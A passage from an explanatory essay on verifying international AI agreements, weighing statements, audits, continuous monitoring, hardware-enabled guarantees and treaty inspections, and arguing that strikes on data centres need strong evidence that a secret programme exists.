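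Institutions can reasonably set different thresholds for the same evidence. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* points out that a university may worry most about accusing an innocent student, while a journal may worry most about publishing invented citations. Similarly, a health ministry and an air force could both accept the 15.6 per cent figure and act differently.

A statement alone could justify some decisions, because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For example, a government might agree to talks with a rival that says it has stopped a programme, or a company might postpone a product launch by a few days after a competitor announces a pause.

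An audit is a better basis for commitments that last months, such as lifting a trade restriction, insuring a laboratory or signing a supply contract. A United Nations brief on verifying advanced AI (2025) lists claims that one party might be able to confirm about another, including claims about the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of compute in use. An auditor with access to a company's records could check many of these, but only for the places and dates the auditor examined.

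Continuous monitoring is necessary when one party gives up something important because another has done the same. If a competitor had halted its training because of OpenAI's September announcement, it could have stayed idle for 22 days while OpenAI was training again. A yearly audit would have revealed that training had resumed far too late for the competitor to respond.

Monitoring would not have to be perfect for an AI agreement to hold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how devices built into AI chips could enforce agreements, models when two countries would keep to one. If both believe that competing without an agreement carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, then under the study's other assumptions neither would gain by cheating unless cheating gave it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. Monitors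 would therefore need to detect cheating early enough for the other side to catch up. But a leader who thought AI was safe, or who cared about winning above everything else, might cheat at much lower odds.

### When proof of absence becomes a pretext

A serious objection to demanding evidence is that a hostile government can use the demand as an excuse. No inspection can prove that a programme does not exist, so a government that insists on proof will never get it and can claim that it has to race or attack. In 2003, Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, and the invasion went ahead.

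*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a former national security adviser wanted the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider striking Chinese data centres. Plan A also relies on the threat of destroying computers. Before either country carried out that threat, somebody would have to decide, possibly within days, whether a gap in the chip records was a clerical error or a secret project.

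Different actions need different evidence. A government may reasonably keep up its defences because nobody has proved that a programme is absent, but it should have strong evidence that one exists before it attacks. The 2.4 per cent chance of a programme that remains after any number of clean inspections is a good reason to keep funding vaccines, but it is far too low to justify a war.

Someone who believes that a secret AI project could kill everyone may think that no inspection can justify holding back. If failing to act would be a thousand times worse than attacking needlessly, an attack is justified once the probability that the project exists exceeds about 0.1 per cent, and no inspection could bring the estimate below that. But this calculation leaves out much of the harm an attack would do. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could itself cause a catastrophe, and the attack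 helps only to the extent that it reduces the danger. The strikes on Iran wrecked its enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to say where its uranium was. Similarly, if the fear is that hurried development will lead to disaster, a country that races against a rival's imaginary project adds to the danger it is worried about.

Governments can also agree in advance on how to respond to a suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspections of suspected sites on credible information, up to 20 times a year in each country. It would also cancel any contract that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a violation, and count mistreating a whistleblower as a violation too. If ten of 1,000 buildings were forbidden sites, 20 random inspections would have only about an 18 per cent chance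 of finding any of them. Inspectors could do much better if an informant had told them where to look.

A government that asks for an inspection could state beforehand what it would count as a clean result and what it would do in return, such as lifting a particular sanction. The accused country would then have a reason to admit inspectors. If the government dismissed a clean result, its allies could see that it had changed its terms.
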